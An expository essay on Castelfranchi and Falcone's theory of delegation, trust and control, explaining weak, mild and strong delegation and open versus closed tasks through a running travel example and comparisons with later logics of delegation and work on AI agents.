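# Degrees of delegation, and how trust and control depend on each other

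## Delegation, trust and control: the basic notions

An agent delegates when it counts on another agent's action as part of its own plan. A manager delegates by having an assistant book a flight, and a shopper does so by letting a program find the lowest price and pay. Trust is, roughly, the belief that the other agent is able and willing to do its part. Control means monitoring the work and being able to intervene in it. Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish the three. "I trust her with the budget" can mean that the speaker has a good opinion of her or that she now holds the budget. In the mid-1990s two researchers in Rome, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, began to distinguish these notions in terms that apply to both people and software.

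Ana must be at a meeting in Milan by noon on Thursday. She could book a train herself, ride with a colleague who has a car and is going to the same meeting, or ask an assistant to arrange the journey (whether the assistant is a person or a program doesn't matter yet). What she delegates, what she believes about the colleague or the assistant, and how closely she watches them are separate questions, and each has more than one possible answer.

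### Acting "on behalf of" someone

Castelfranchi came to the subject from psychology and the study of language. He joined the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in 1971. According to Castelfranchi's *Curriculum Vitae*, he worked from early on with a notion of goal influenced by cybernetics, in which a goal is a representation of a future state of the world that guides what an agent does. Falcone has a degree in physics and, according to ISTC-CNR's profile of Rino Falcone, worked in the voice laboratory of the computer maker Olivetti before turning to planning and multi-agent systems at the same research council.

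Those systems prompted the theory. A software agent is a program that pursues goals with some independence from its user, and in the 1990s a branch of artificial intelligence was building systems of many such agents, which had to divide work among themselves. In most of these systems, one agent sent out a request or an announcement, and another answered with a bid, a promise or a contract (Falcone and Castelfranchi, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, 1999). Norman and Reed (2009) give a typical case, a program that buys goods for its user in an electronic marketplace. This pattern worked well enough in code, but it lacked an account of what one agent hands over when it makes a request and what the other takes on when it promises. Castelfranchi's *Curriculum Vitae* describes the field's concepts as clear and operational but also naive, with too little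 psychology and social science behind them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone first set out the theory in a four-page conference paper, *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), and followed it with a workshop paper, *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling* (1996). In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), they gave three reasons for developing it. First, a leading definition of "agent" is something that performs tasks on behalf of someone, and "on behalf of" has no exact meaning without a theory of what delegating a task involves. Second, an agent's autonomy depends on the kind of delegation it has received. Third, in cooperation one agent hands over a goal and another takes it on, so any theory of cooperation has to describe both actions.

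Falcone and Castelfranchi expected software agents to be used mainly where the user lacks the expertise, speed of reaction or local and up-to-date information that the work requires, rather than for dull work the user could do alone. Such a user cannot specify every step in advance, so the agent needs room to decide things. But the more it decides, the more likely the result is to differ from what the user had in mind. The designer therefore has to be able to specify how much the user delegated, and in what respect.

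### Goals, plans and tasks

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a late restatement of the theory, defines goals, actions and plans in terms that have changed little since the 1990s. A goal is a state of the world that an agent wants to be true. An action is something the agent can do, and it has results and preconditions that make it feasible. A plan combines actions to reach a goal. Ana's goal is to be in the meeting room by noon on Thursday. Her plan might be to find a suitable train, buy a ticket, reach the station, ride to Milan and walk the rest.

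When one agent delegates a task to another, the task τ = (α, g) consists of an action α and the result g that the action should bring about. Falcone and Castelfranchi pair the two because delegating either one involves delegating the other. Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it. If Ana tells her assistant to buy a ticket for the 8:10, she expects the purchase to get her a seat on that train. Conversely, whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly without knowing which. If Ana says only "get me to Milan by noon", the assistant will have to do something, and she may never find out what. The delegator can specify both the action and the result or leave one of them open, and much of the theory is about what follows when one is left open.

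When an agent A delegates a task τ to an agent B, A needs or wants τ done, and A's plan includes B doing it. Falcone and Castelfranchi write this as Delegates(A, B, τ). They define it entirely by the agents' beliefs, goals and intentions. At the most basic level, only A's are required, so B need not have agreed to the task or even know about it. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, in which a delegate knows about the delegation.

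Adoption is the counterpart on B's side. B adopts A's goal when B has that goal because it is A's, and only for as long as it is A's. Suppose the organisers move the meeting to Rome. An assistant who has adopted Ana's goal stops looking for trains to Milan, because Ana no longer needs one. A colleague who was driving to Milan anyway, to see his mother, still goes. Before the change, the two might have been equally useful to Ana, but only the assistant was acting on her behalf. Adoption can also be one-sided. The colleague may check that Ana's train is running without her asking or ever learning of it.

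### Trust is a state of mind, delegation an act

To trust her colleague to drive her to Milan, Ana must believe that he is competent and willing to do it. For a being with a mind, being willing means intending to do something and sticking to that intention. Ana must also believe that she depends on him, either because she cannot get there without him or because she does better with him. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) treats these as the core beliefs in trust, which it calls "the mental counter-part of delegation".

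Trust is a counterpart of delegation but can exist without it. In the 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that A has only a "potential for relying on" B when A has a goal, believes that B can and will achieve it, and prefers to get it done through B. The decision to rely on B requires two further goals, that the task be achieved through B and that A not do it itself. For example, Ana may trust her colleague to drive well and arrive on time but still take the train, in which case she has delegated nothing to him.

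When researchers ask people how much they trust something, a high rating is poor evidence that they have stopped overseeing the work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), which measures trust and intended delegation side by side, notes that people with high trust may still oversee a task if it feels consequential or if they feel personally answerable for it.

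Trust also differs from delegation in that it comes in degrees. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this point against the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who reserved the word "trust" for cases where the harm from a disappointed expectation would exceed the benefit from a fulfilled one. On that definition, trust begins only at a certain level of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone see no reason for such a threshold, since every uncertain plan that involves someone else takes some trust, and more when the risk is greater. The decision to delegate does have a threshold, because the agent delegates if the trust is sufficient and otherwise does not.

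To make the degree of trust more than a figure of speech, they compute it from the strength of the beliefs that make it up:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance, where performance = intention × persistence

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible Ana finds one of four beliefs: that circumstances will allow the drive, that her colleague can do it, that he intends to, and that he will not change his mind. If she rates these at 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is about 0.73. She therefore has more than a one in four chance of missing the start of the meeting, even though she rates each belief at 0.9 or higher. Whether 0.73 is enough depends on what she stands to lose and how much risk she tolerates. She might accept the lift for a routine meeting but refuse it for a job interview, even if her opinion of her colleague is the same.

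Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent. This is in some tension with the paper's own point that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting them to notice problems and create opportunities. A good driver, for example, finds a way round a traffic jam. When ability raises opportunity in this way, the product underestimates Ana's chances, so the formula is best read as a rough guide to which beliefs matter.

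### Trust in the delegate and trust in the outcome

In the product, ability, intention and persistence are facts about the colleague, while opportunity covers outside circumstances such as the road, the weather and the car park. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore distinguish two meanings of "trust". Trust in the delegate is the belief that the delegate is able and willing to do its part. Trust in the outcome is the belief that the goal will be reached, taking into account circumstances and safeguards as well as the delegate. With the numbers above, Ana's trust in her colleague is about 0.81 and her trust in the outcome is about 0.73.

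People can trust an outcome without trusting anybody. If trains to Milan are frequent, Ana can be confident of arriving by noon without having an opinion about the people who run them. She can also trust a person without trusting the outcome, as when she has complete faith in her colleague but thinks that nobody could make the drive in this snow.

Oliver Williamson argued that, in commerce at least, calling the acceptance of a risk "trust" adds nothing to the calculation of probabilities, gains and losses. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability, but they reply that the same overall probability can come from different parts. Suppose Ana rates her colleague at 0.9 and the roads at 0.6, or the other way round. In the first case it makes sense to leave earlier or choose another route, and in the second to talk to the colleague, remind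 him or find somebody else. Ana needs the separate ratings to choose between these responses, because their product is 0.54 in both cases.

They add that people may delegate in one of the two cases and refuse in the other, although the totals are equal. The paper supports this psychological claim only with examples, but the point about remedies needs no experiment. A defender of Williamson could still reply that the parts are probabilities too, as the paper's formula shows, so a sufficiently detailed calculation would contain everything Ana needs. That may be right, but the detail would then consist of her beliefs about the circumstances and the other's competence and willingness, which are most of what the paper means by trust.

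### How an all-or-nothing decision can have levels

If the decision to delegate has no degrees, the phrase "levels of delegation", which the authors put into title after title, looks like a contradiction. It stops looking like one once the question whether to delegate is kept apart from the question of how. Ana either counts on the assistant or does not. If she does, three features of the arrangement can still vary:

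- what the delegate knows and has agreed to, from a delegate who has no idea that anyone is counting on it, through one whom the delegator has nudged into acting, to one who has accepted a request
- how fully the delegator specifies the task, from an exact action to a bare result
- who monitors the work and can intervene in it, if anyone does

None of the three features determines the others. Suppose the assistant has agreed to arrange the journey. Ana can specify the 8:10 train and a window seat, or say only "by noon". Either way, she can ask to see the booking before the assistant pays, or hear nothing more until Thursday. The same options exist without an agreement. If the colleague is going by train this time, Ana may plan to follow him when he leaves the office, without telling him. She may count on a precise act, such as his getting up at nine, or only on the result that he takes a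 train that arrives in time. In either case, she may watch his desk or rely on hearing the door. Two options for each feature therefore give eight possible arrangements.

So degrees of delegation do not fall on a single scale. An exact instruction that nobody checks and a broad assignment under constant watch differ in both how specific the task is and how closely it is monitored, and the theory does not establish which involves more delegation. Beyond these three features, the 1998 paper also considers whether the delegate may pass the task on and how far its help goes beyond the request. *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) counts the delegate's freedom to reopen negotiation as a separate dimension.

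The features are independent in the sense that every combination is possible, but they can still be related in practice. The more people trust a delegate, the less they tend to control the work and specify the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone list too little control and tasks left too open for the delegate to handle among the effects of over-confidence, and too many checks and too much specification among the effects of excessive caution. Agreement also affects control. If Ana sees the colleague she is secretly following head for the wrong platform, she can hardly correct him without giving herself away.

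The arrangement can also change during the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe how either side can adjust it. The delegator may take back some of the delegate's freedom after a crisis of trust, or the delegate may narrow or widen its own role because it has more or less confidence in itself, or in the circumstances, than the delegator had. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* argues that delegation is rarely a single decision at the beginning or end of a task, and proposes recording how responsibility shifts between a person and an AI system over the course of an activity. Each decision to delegate can still be a yes-or-no choice, but the share of the activity that a person delegates is a matter of degree. Over a morning, for example, Ana may let the assistant choose the train, change the booking herself, and hand the problem back to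 the assistant when the train is cancelled.

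## Weak, mild and strong delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) distinguish delegation with the delegate's agreement from delegation without it, a distinction still in use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), on AI agents that act on their own initiative, describes Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of delegation as running from mere reliance to agreed adoption.

Suppose Ana is driving her own car to a meeting in Milan. She has never been to the building, which is hard to find, but another colleague, Marta, knows the way and is driving there too. Ana can follow Marta's car without telling her, which is weak delegation. If Ana fears that Marta will set off too late, she can mention some road works within Marta's earshot so that Marta leaves early, which is mild delegation. Or she can ask Marta to lead the way, and Marta can agree, which is strong delegation. In all three cases,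 Ana relies on Marta's drive for a step missing from her own plan, which is finding the way to the building.

### Counting on what someone will do anyway

In weak delegation the delegator uses an action that the delegate would do in any case. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this exploitation, with "no agreement, no request or even influence". They give six conditions, which for Ana and Marta come out as follows:

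- (a) Ana wants the task done, that is, she wants Marta to make the drive and so provide a car to follow.
- (b) Ana believes that Marta is able to do it.
- (c) Ana believes that Marta will do it in time and, since Marta has a mind, that Marta intends to.
- (d) Ana prefers to get it done through Marta, because she believes that she depends on her, either for this task or for the larger goal of reaching the meeting.
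- (e) Ana has the goal that the task be done through Marta.
- (f) For as long as she has that goal, Ana also has the goal of not doing the task herself.

All six conditions describe Ana's mind, so she can delegate to Marta without Marta knowing. Condition (f) distinguishes delegating from merely driving the same route. If Ana follows her own satnav all the way and happens to notice Marta ahead, she has delegated nothing. She can keep the satnav in the glove compartment in case she loses sight of Marta and still be delegating, because (f) fails only when she stops planning on Marta.

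The trust Ana needs here is mostly a prediction that Marta can find the building and won't change her mind about going. It doesn't matter whether Marta likes Ana or keeps her promises. This kind of trust requires little, but it is risky because Marta will drive exactly as if Ana were not there. She may stop to drop a child at school, or go through a barrier that opens only for her permit. She may hear on the way that the meeting has moved and turn round without considering the car behind. In each case, Ana's prediction would be wrong even though Marta had made no mistake.

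### Inducing the action without asking for it

Now suppose that condition (c) fails because Marta usually leaves at the last minute. The 1999 paper has no category between silently exploiting Marta's drive and making an agreement with her. The wider theory does have one, mild delegation, in which the delegator induces the wanted action without a request or an agreement. Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 version of the theory already treats the interaction between the agents as one dimension of delegation. Most of the conditions for weak delegation still apply, but instead of believing that Marta will leave early by herself, Ana believes that Marta will come to intend to leave early if Ana does something first, and Ana does it for that reason.

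Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) distinguishes weak social action, which rests on beliefs about other agents' minds, from strong social action, which rests on goals about their minds and actions. When Ana secretly follows Marta, she has the goal that Marta make the drive, by condition (e), but she doesn't want to change what Marta thinks. When she mentions the road works, she wants Marta to form a belief and then an intention. The distinction between weak and strong social action therefore doesn't exactly match the one between weak and mild delegation, but mild delegation is where the delegator starts trying to influence the delegate's mind.

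This takes a more detailed model of Marta. Ana has to believe that Marta trusts what she overhears, hates being late, and will leave earlier if she hears about road works. Any of these beliefs may be false. Marta may take the train instead, which would be worse for Ana than a late start, or leave early by a back road so complicated that Ana loses her. Ana controls only the news, and Marta decides how to respond to it based on her own goals, which don't include being followed by Ana.

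### Request, agreement and commitment

Strong delegation, which the 1999 paper calls "strict", comes about in two stages. Before Ana asks, she must want the task done, believe that Marta is able to do it, and prefer to get it done through Marta. Marta must also believe that she is able to do it. The belief that Marta *will* do it is absent at this stage, although weak delegation requires it from the start. People often ask because they don't know what the other person will do, and they form this belief when the other person says yes.

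After the agreement, Ana and Marta hold a set of mutual beliefs: each believes them, believes that the other believes them, and so on. The set includes the four original conditions and adds six more:

- Ana believes that Marta will do the task in time.
- Ana has the goal that the task be done through Marta.
- Ana has the goal of not doing it herself.
- Marta is socially committed to Ana to do the task for her.
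- Marta believes that Ana wants it done.
- Marta intends to do it for Ana.

Because these beliefs are mutual, Marta knows that Ana isn't finding her own way and will be lost if they become separated, so she has a reason to wait after the toll booth. The words "for Ana" mean that Marta intends to get Ana to the meeting, not just to drive there herself as in weak delegation, so she will signal early and telephone if she falls ill.

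Strong delegation requires a different kind of trust from weak delegation, not simply more or less of it. Ana no longer needs to predict Marta's private plans with confidence, but she has to believe that Marta keeps her word. She also has to believe that Marta can lead another car through traffic, which is harder than driving alone. Castelfranchi and Falcone, in their 2000 paper, add a belief in the delegate's self-confidence, arguing that it is difficult to trust someone who doesn't trust himself. Marta may be able to lead but doubt that she can, and then she may refuse or hesitate at every roundabout.

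The same paper rejects the view that people who are trusted always gain by letting the truster down. Trust may also give them a motive not to disappoint, or a chance to show what they can do, but only if they know they are trusted. If Ana hides her trust from Marta, Marta can't try to live up to it.

Asking can fail in its own ways. Marta may refuse, which may leave Ana worse off than before, because following her after a refusal would be embarrassing. Marta may also agree but then forget, mistakenly think Ana wanted directions by text message, or do her best and get lost.

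### Disappointment and complaint

Suppose Marta, on the way to Milan, decides to skip the meeting and visit a friend, and Ana ends up in a suburb. Ana is disappointed whatever the form of delegation, because she expected to be elsewhere. If Marta had agreed to lead the way, Ana can also complain to her, and Marta owes her at least an explanation.

This difference comes from the social commitment that the agreement creates, which Marta has *to Ana*. Marta can no longer drop the plan on her own. She has to ask Ana to release her, or at least warn Ana. If Marta breaks the agreement, Ana can ask her to make up for it, whereas if Ana was following in secret, she can only predict better next time. The strength of Ana's expectation can't account for the difference, because she may have been just as sure of Marta, on equally good evidence, when she was following unnoticed. Marta's intention can't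 account for it either, because in that case too Marta intended to drive to the meeting and then changed her mind, as she was free to do.

The 1999 definition lists both the delegate's commitment and the delegate's intention, but a delegate can be committed without intending to act. Marta might agree to lead just to end the conversation, without intending to do it. She then doesn't believe that she intends to do it, so she and Ana can't mutually believe it, and on a literal reading no strong delegation has taken place. Yet Ana has more reason to complain than if Marta had tried and got lost. It seems more sensible to say that the agreement creates the commitment, and that a sincere delegate also has the intention.

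A person can have a complaint against someone who never agreed to anything. If Marta drives with broken brake lights and Ana runs into her, Ana has a right to object because Marta owes a duty to everyone on the road. Having planned her journey around Marta does not strengthen Ana's complaint. In the mild case, Marta may have grounds to complain about the delegation itself, because Ana arranged things so that Marta would get up an hour early, without asking her.

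### Machines, silent helpers, lies and orders

Conditions (a) to (f) apply to a machine almost unchanged. Falcone and Castelfranchi require a belief about the delegate's intention only where the delegate has a mind, and they say explicitly that an agent can delegate in this basic sense to something without one. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), likewise treat reliance on objects and tools as the most basic, non-social form of trust. When Ana steers by the illuminated sign on the roof of the building, she uses something that would shine anyway, just as she uses Marta's drive. Setting an alarm clock is closer to mild delegation because she causes the ringing she counts on, although the clock forms no intention.

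A program that replies "I'll take care of it" is harder to classify. Strong delegation would require it to have beliefs and intentions and to be committed to Ana, and she can't tell from the reply alone whether it meets any of these conditions. She can get some evidence by seeing whether the program keeps looking for trains when its first attempt fails, and whether it stops when she cancels the trip. But a commitment also means that the delegate can be held to account. If the program leaves her stranded, she will complain to the company that sold it, based on her agreement with that company. Mild delegation may be enough to describe her dealings with the program itself.

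A person can also know about the reliance without having agreed to it. Halfway to Milan, Marta recognises Ana's car in her mirror. If she drives on as before, the delegation is still weak, because strong delegation requires acceptance as well as knowledge. Then she begins to wait at junctions. She has now adopted Ana's goal of her own accord, and Ana benefits without having any claim to Marta's help. Later, Ana flashes her lights in thanks and Marta waves. The 1999 paper defines strong delegation by an explicit agreement in response to a request or order, and the two women have made no such agreement. But nearly all the mutual beliefs on its list may now be in place, since each woman knows that Ana is following, that Marta intends her to, and that Ana has stopped reading the signs, so only the commitment is in doubt. There is a good case that Marta owes Ana at least a signal before she stops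 helping, because she has encouraged Ana to rely on her. If so, two people can reach an agreement without making a request or speaking, provided that both openly act on it.

Ana's delegation would still be mild if she had made up the road works, because the definition requires her to induce Marta's action but doesn't require her to do so truthfully. The lie does make the plan more fragile, since Marta's new intention depends on a false belief that she could correct by checking a traffic report. It would also give Marta a serious grievance, rather than mild irritation at having been steered.

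Deception in a request is a bigger problem for the definition. Suppose Ana asks Marta to lead the way only to get her out of the office that morning. Marta accepts and sets off, and the agreement looks complete to anyone watching. But they don't share the belief that Ana wants a car to follow, because Ana knows she doesn't. Marta has agreed to help with a goal Ana doesn't have, and Ana would have little right to complain if Marta turned back.

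Falcone and Castelfranchi allow strong delegation to begin with either a request or an order, but Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, treat the two as distinct acts, neither of which implies the other. In their example of delegation by order, a company president sends an employee to represent the firm at a meeting with journalists. The employee cannot refuse, and the order creates the obligation, provided that the president has the authority to impose it. Similarly, if Marta works for Ana and Ana orders her to lead the way, the order creates the obligation, and Marta's "yes" only confirms that she has heard. Ana can still complain if Marta fails to appear, but her complaint is based on the terms on which Marta took the job.

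Agreement also carries less information when the delegate couldn't have refused. Strong delegation requires the delegate to believe it can do the task. A volunteer who doubts this can decline, but a subordinate may keep quiet. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) takes two ideas about this from research on human organisations. An "authority gradient", a term from aviation, is a gap in experience or rank wide enough to stop people from voicing concerns. A "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that people who accept an authority carry out without thinking.

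The three Google DeepMind researchers expect similar trouble with AI agents, which may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because their training favours agreeableness and following instructions. When a task passes from one agent to a second and then a third, a small misunderstanding can pass along with it, because each agent complies without considering what the task is for. The researchers propose designing agents to question the delegator, or ask a human to check, when a request is permissible but ambiguous in context. In the terms used here, an agent's acceptance would then be stronger evidence, because the agent could have withheld it.

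### Whether weak delegation is only reliance

Many people, including Longin and Nguyen, would say that Ana has delegated nothing to a colleague who doesn't know she is there. Longin and Nguyen accept that delegation requires reliance but deny that reliance is enough, because one delegates by communicating, as one requests or orders. They criticise Falcone and Castelfranchi for leaving the communication implicit and for omitting much of what a delegator presupposes. The criticism is partly fair even for strong delegation. The 1999 paper mentions a request or order in its prose, but its formal conditions omit that act and include only the states of mind and commitment that result from it.

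Their own definition of delegation by request can be written, in slightly simplified notation, as:

ReqDel(i, j, α, β) = Do(i, β) ∧ Rely(i, j, α) ∧ CommInt(i, j, Rely(i, j, α) ∧ Perm(j, α), β) ∧ Power(i, Perm(j, α), β) ∧ Forbid(j, α)

*i* is the delegator, *j* the delegate, α the delegated action, and β whatever *i* says or does in order to delegate. The formula requires *i* to do β and to rely on *j* to do α. *i* must intend β to communicate to *j* both this reliance and permission to do α. *i* must also have the power to give that permission, and *j* must not have had the permission before. Longin and Nguyen illustrate this with a car owner and a mechanic. The mechanic may not touch the engine without the owner's permission, which the owner's request also grants.

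The communicative condition defines the difference between mild and strong delegation. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Longin and Nguyen say that *i* intends to communicate something to *j* only if *i* wants *j* to recognise that *i* wants *j* to believe it. Ana wants Marta to believe that there are road works, but doesn't want her to recognise that Ana is counting on an early start. She therefore drops a hint for Marta to overhear instead of making a request, which would reveal that she is relying on Marta.

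However, the formula excludes too much to define all delegation. Marta needed no permission to drive to Milan, so under the last condition Ana could ask her to lead the way but could not delegate it to her. Nor could Ana delegate looking up train times to an assistant, since anybody may do that. The condition suits tasks that require the delegator's permission, such as repairing her car or signing in her name. The formula also omits acceptance, so all its conditions can hold before Marta has heard Ana's message. Longin and Nguyen leave the effects of delegation on the delegate's obligations to later work, so their definition does not yet include the commitment that gives Ana grounds for complaint.

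A second version of the objection concerns responsibility. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, treat delegation as a special case of responsibility, in which certain actions, often communicative ones, transfer it from one agent to another. "Transfer" is slightly misleading, because the delegator doesn't lose what the delegate gains. Writing SₓA for "x is responsible for achieving A", they accept two principles:

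SₓSᵧA → SᵧA

SₓSᵧA → SₓA

If Ana is responsible for the fact that Marta is responsible for fetching a guest speaker from the station, then Marta is responsible for fetching the speaker, and so is Ana. The second principle, which makes Ana responsible too, comes from the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person, which the logician Brian Chellas had brought into the logic of action. Not everyone can accept this principle, because in the logic of Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff every combination of the agents' choices is possible, so whatever Ana chooses, Marta can still choose otherwise. Ana can therefore never bring it about that Marta brings something about, and SₓSᵧA is false whenever x and y are different agents. Norman and Reed need a looser notion of responsibility, one that an order or a request is enough to establish.

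Their logic distinguishes weak from strong delegation. If Ana just assumes that Marta will notice the speaker at the station and offer a lift, she hasn't made Marta responsible for anything, and the speaker can blame only Ana. But these principles cover only successes, because SₓA implies that A has come about. The two formulas therefore don't directly show who is responsible if the speaker is left waiting at the station.

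Tomašev and colleagues write that delegation requires assigning responsibility and authority, and so brings accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing a task into manageable parts. An AI agent that is to buy Ana's ticket must be able to charge her card, and it matters a great deal what else it can charge. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* says that an agent that delegates onward may not give a sub-agent more authority than it received itself. Giving an agent responsibility without authority is no better. If an assistant must get Ana to Milan by noon but may not spend any money, the assistant will be blamed for a failure that Ana caused by withholding the money.

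The best reply for Falcone and Castelfranchi is that all these accounts presuppose the plan structure that weak delegation describes. Longin and Nguyen's own formula includes Rely(i, j, α), which remains without the communication and the permission. Their notion of reliance requires only that the delegator have the other's action as a chosen goal and think it possible. Weak delegation also requires Ana to believe that Marta will act, to prefer this to the alternatives and to refrain from doing the task herself. These requirements explain why Ana needs to predict Marta's behaviour and what she loses if the prediction is wrong, whether or not she has spoken to Marta. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that an AI agent may delegate to a specialist model that has no notable agency, although it is hard to see how such a model could be accountable for anything.

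The reply succeeds as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't show that the ordinary meaning of "delegation" is wrong. A single term for all three kinds is useful to Falcone and Castelfranchi, who want to explain how one agent's plan can contain another's action. Tomašev and colleagues want to design arrangements in which somebody answers for the result, so weak delegation is close to the opposite of what they need. Confusing the two uses could lead someone to conclude that Marta shares the responsibility for Ana's late arrival because Ana had "delegated" the navigation to her. As long as Ana follows unnoticed, she has given Marta no authority or duty, and Ana alone is responsible if she is late.

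## Open and closed delegation

Marta's agreement to lead the way to Milan commits her to getting Ana there, but not to a particular road. An agreement can leave the delegate a great deal to decide or almost nothing. Suppose Ana goes by train instead and asks her assistant, Paolo, to arrange the trip. She could tell him "Book the 7:10, second class, seat 14A", "Book me a morning train", or just "Get me to Milan by noon".

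Falcone and Castelfranchi treat such instructions as points on a scale. At one end is closed delegation, in which the delegator fully specifies an action and expects the delegate only to execute it. At the other is open delegation, in which she specifies a result, or an action too abstract to carry out without further planning. The delegate's discretion consists of the decisions she leaves to him. Paolo has almost none if she gives him a seat number. If she only says "by noon", he chooses the train and the fare, and might even choose a coach, but he first has to find a plan and perhaps decide between several.

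The definitions depend on what each side believes about the task, so the two sides can disagree about how open it is. If Ana mentions the 7:10 only as an example of an early train, Paolo may find it full and report that he couldn't do what she asked. She may also leave more open than she realises. Tomašev and colleagues note that experienced people sometimes overestimate what a junior colleague knows and so give under-specified requests. If Ana asks a new assistant for "the usual train", she thinks she has given an exact instruction, but the assistant has to guess.

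A delegator can also leave open whether and when to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi's formula for this is an instruction to do something "if it is the case", where the delegate has to judge what the case is. This kind of openness is separate from openness about the action, so the two can occur together or apart:

| | Condition specified | Condition left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Action specified** | "If the 7:10 isn't running, book the 7:40." | "If need be, book the 7:40." |
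| **Action left open** | "If the 7:10 isn't running, find another way." | "If need be, find another way." |

Even the top left instruction leaves Paolo something to decide, because he has to find out whether the train is running. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that testing a condition can be a complex action that needs its own plan. If a railway app and a station announcement disagree, Paolo has to choose which to believe. With "if need be", he also has to decide how long a delay must be to justify rebooking. He might rebook too readily or fail to rebook when he should, and Ana will find the second mistake harder to notice because no new ticket arrives.

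### What the delegate answers for

Norman and Reed criticise Falcone and Castelfranchi for always pairing an action with a result. Norman and Reed's logic uses the operator S for responsibility for a state of affairs and the operator T for responsibility for an action. Tₓα means that x is responsible for executing action α.

Ana (x) delegates an action α to Paolo (y) when SₓTᵧα holds, and a result A when SₓSᵧA holds. Suppose α is the purchase of a ticket for the 7:10 train and A is Ana's presence in Milan by noon. Paolo buys the ticket, but the railway cancels the train and Ana doesn't arrive by noon. Paolo has done everything he was responsible for if Ana delegated the purchase, but not if she delegated the arrival, because in this logic SᵧA can be true only if A is true.

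The logic has no rule for deriving SᵧA from Tᵧα. Norman and Reed deliberately leave the connection between actions and their effects to a separate model of causes, partly for ethical reasons. In their example, an aircraft crashes after its control system fails. An inquiry may find that the manufacturer failed in its duty to provide a safe aircraft, but whether the designers are to blame depends on facts about design and testing that no logic of delegation contains.

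Falcone and Castelfranchi could reply that their pair doesn't make Paolo answerable for the result, since either half can be left unspecified. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Their pair helps explain why Ana asked for a ticket at all, and Norman and Reed's two operators are better for recording what Paolo has to answer for.

In this logic, even an exact description of an action may leave open who performs it. Tᵧα makes Paolo responsible for the purchase, but he can satisfy it by having a trainee buy the ticket. Norman and Reed let the delegator add a "guard", a further condition on how the delegate meets the request. A manager who wants a report from the best writer on the team can require that the writer not make anyone else responsible for it. Other guards can fix the means or the timescale, or even require the delegate to find somebody else. A delegator can therefore start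 by specifying only a result, then close the task step by step with conditions such as "by noon", "by train", "for less than €80" and "without involving the trainee".

### Why some openness is unavoidable

People leave tasks open to save effort, or because they don't know how to do them. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that some openness would remain even if neither reason applied. Their argument has roughly these steps:

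1. To specify a task completely, the delegator must know the circumstances in which the delegate will carry it out.
2. Often she doesn't, because the relevant facts are local to the delegate or will emerge only later.
3. Even where her instruction fits the circumstances, an autonomous delegate has to monitor its action and adapt it along the way.
4. Adapting an action involves deciding something about it.
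5. So anyone who delegates to an autonomous agent leaves some decisions to that agent.

The second step shows only that openness is common. The third and fourth steps have to support the stronger claim that it is always present. Ana could try to avoid openness by giving instructions for every case, but ten circumstances that may or may not arise make 1,024 combinations, and she can list only the circumstances she thinks of.

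The fourth step is the most doubtful. If Paolo mistypes the card number and enters it again, he has adapted his action, but few people would say that Ana had delegated a decision to him. If every such correction counts as a decision, the conclusion is true but of little use to a delegator. If only choices that matter to Ana count, some delegations are closed in practice. The argument is most useful as a warning that an instruction may be less complete than it looks. "Book the 7:10" seems exact until Paolo has to choose whether the ticket should be refundable, and his choice could cost Ana the whole fare if the organisers move the meeting.

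### A plan that nobody knows in full

Ana's plan for Thursday includes more than the journey. She has asked Marta to prepare the slides, and she will present them herself. Her delegation to Paolo is partial, because he has only part of the plan and may know nothing about the slides. It is also open, so Ana may not know how he intends to get her to Milan. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that when delegation is both partial and open, people can work together on a plan that they don't share and that nobody knows fully, although each part is known to at least one of them.

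This lets people carry out plans too large for any one person to work out, and it lets Paolo change trains without consulting Marta. However, when each person knows only part of a plan, they may not see how the parts fit together. Suppose Ana means to go through the slides with Marta by phone on the way, and Paolo picks a fast train that spends half the journey in tunnels. Paolo knows about the tunnels and Ana knows about the call, but neither can see the clash. Problems are also harder to fix. If the train is late, Paolo may pay for an expensive taxi because he doesn't know that Ana isn't due to speak until two. One more sentence from Ana about what the journey is for would prevent both mistakes while leaving the task just as open.

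### What openness requires of trust

To ask Paolo for seat 14A, Ana needs to believe that he can and will use a booking site. To ask for arrival by noon, she also needs what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a model of his "intellectual" competence. She has to trust him to find or build a plan, choose sensibly among alternatives, persist with his choice, see that the necessary resources are available, and check his own performance.

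A delegate can be good at some parts of a task and bad at others. If Paolo is good at finding routes but too willing to trade Ana's sleep for a cheap fare, she can ask him for three options and choose one herself. If he chooses well but never reads the confirmation, she can let him choose and then check the ticket. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the delegator takes back planning, choice or control because she trusts some of the delegate's capabilities and not others. That is often the reason, but Ana may also specify a window seat simply because she likes looking out.

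How much trust a delegator needs also depends on how easily they can verify the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a program can check, with open-ended research, which requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A delegator can leave the method of proof open without trusting anyone's judgement, because a bad proof will fail the check. Whether a train arrives by noon is just as easy to verify, but only at noon, when it's too late to choose another. A check can therefore replace trust only if it comes while the delegator can still reject the work without much loss.

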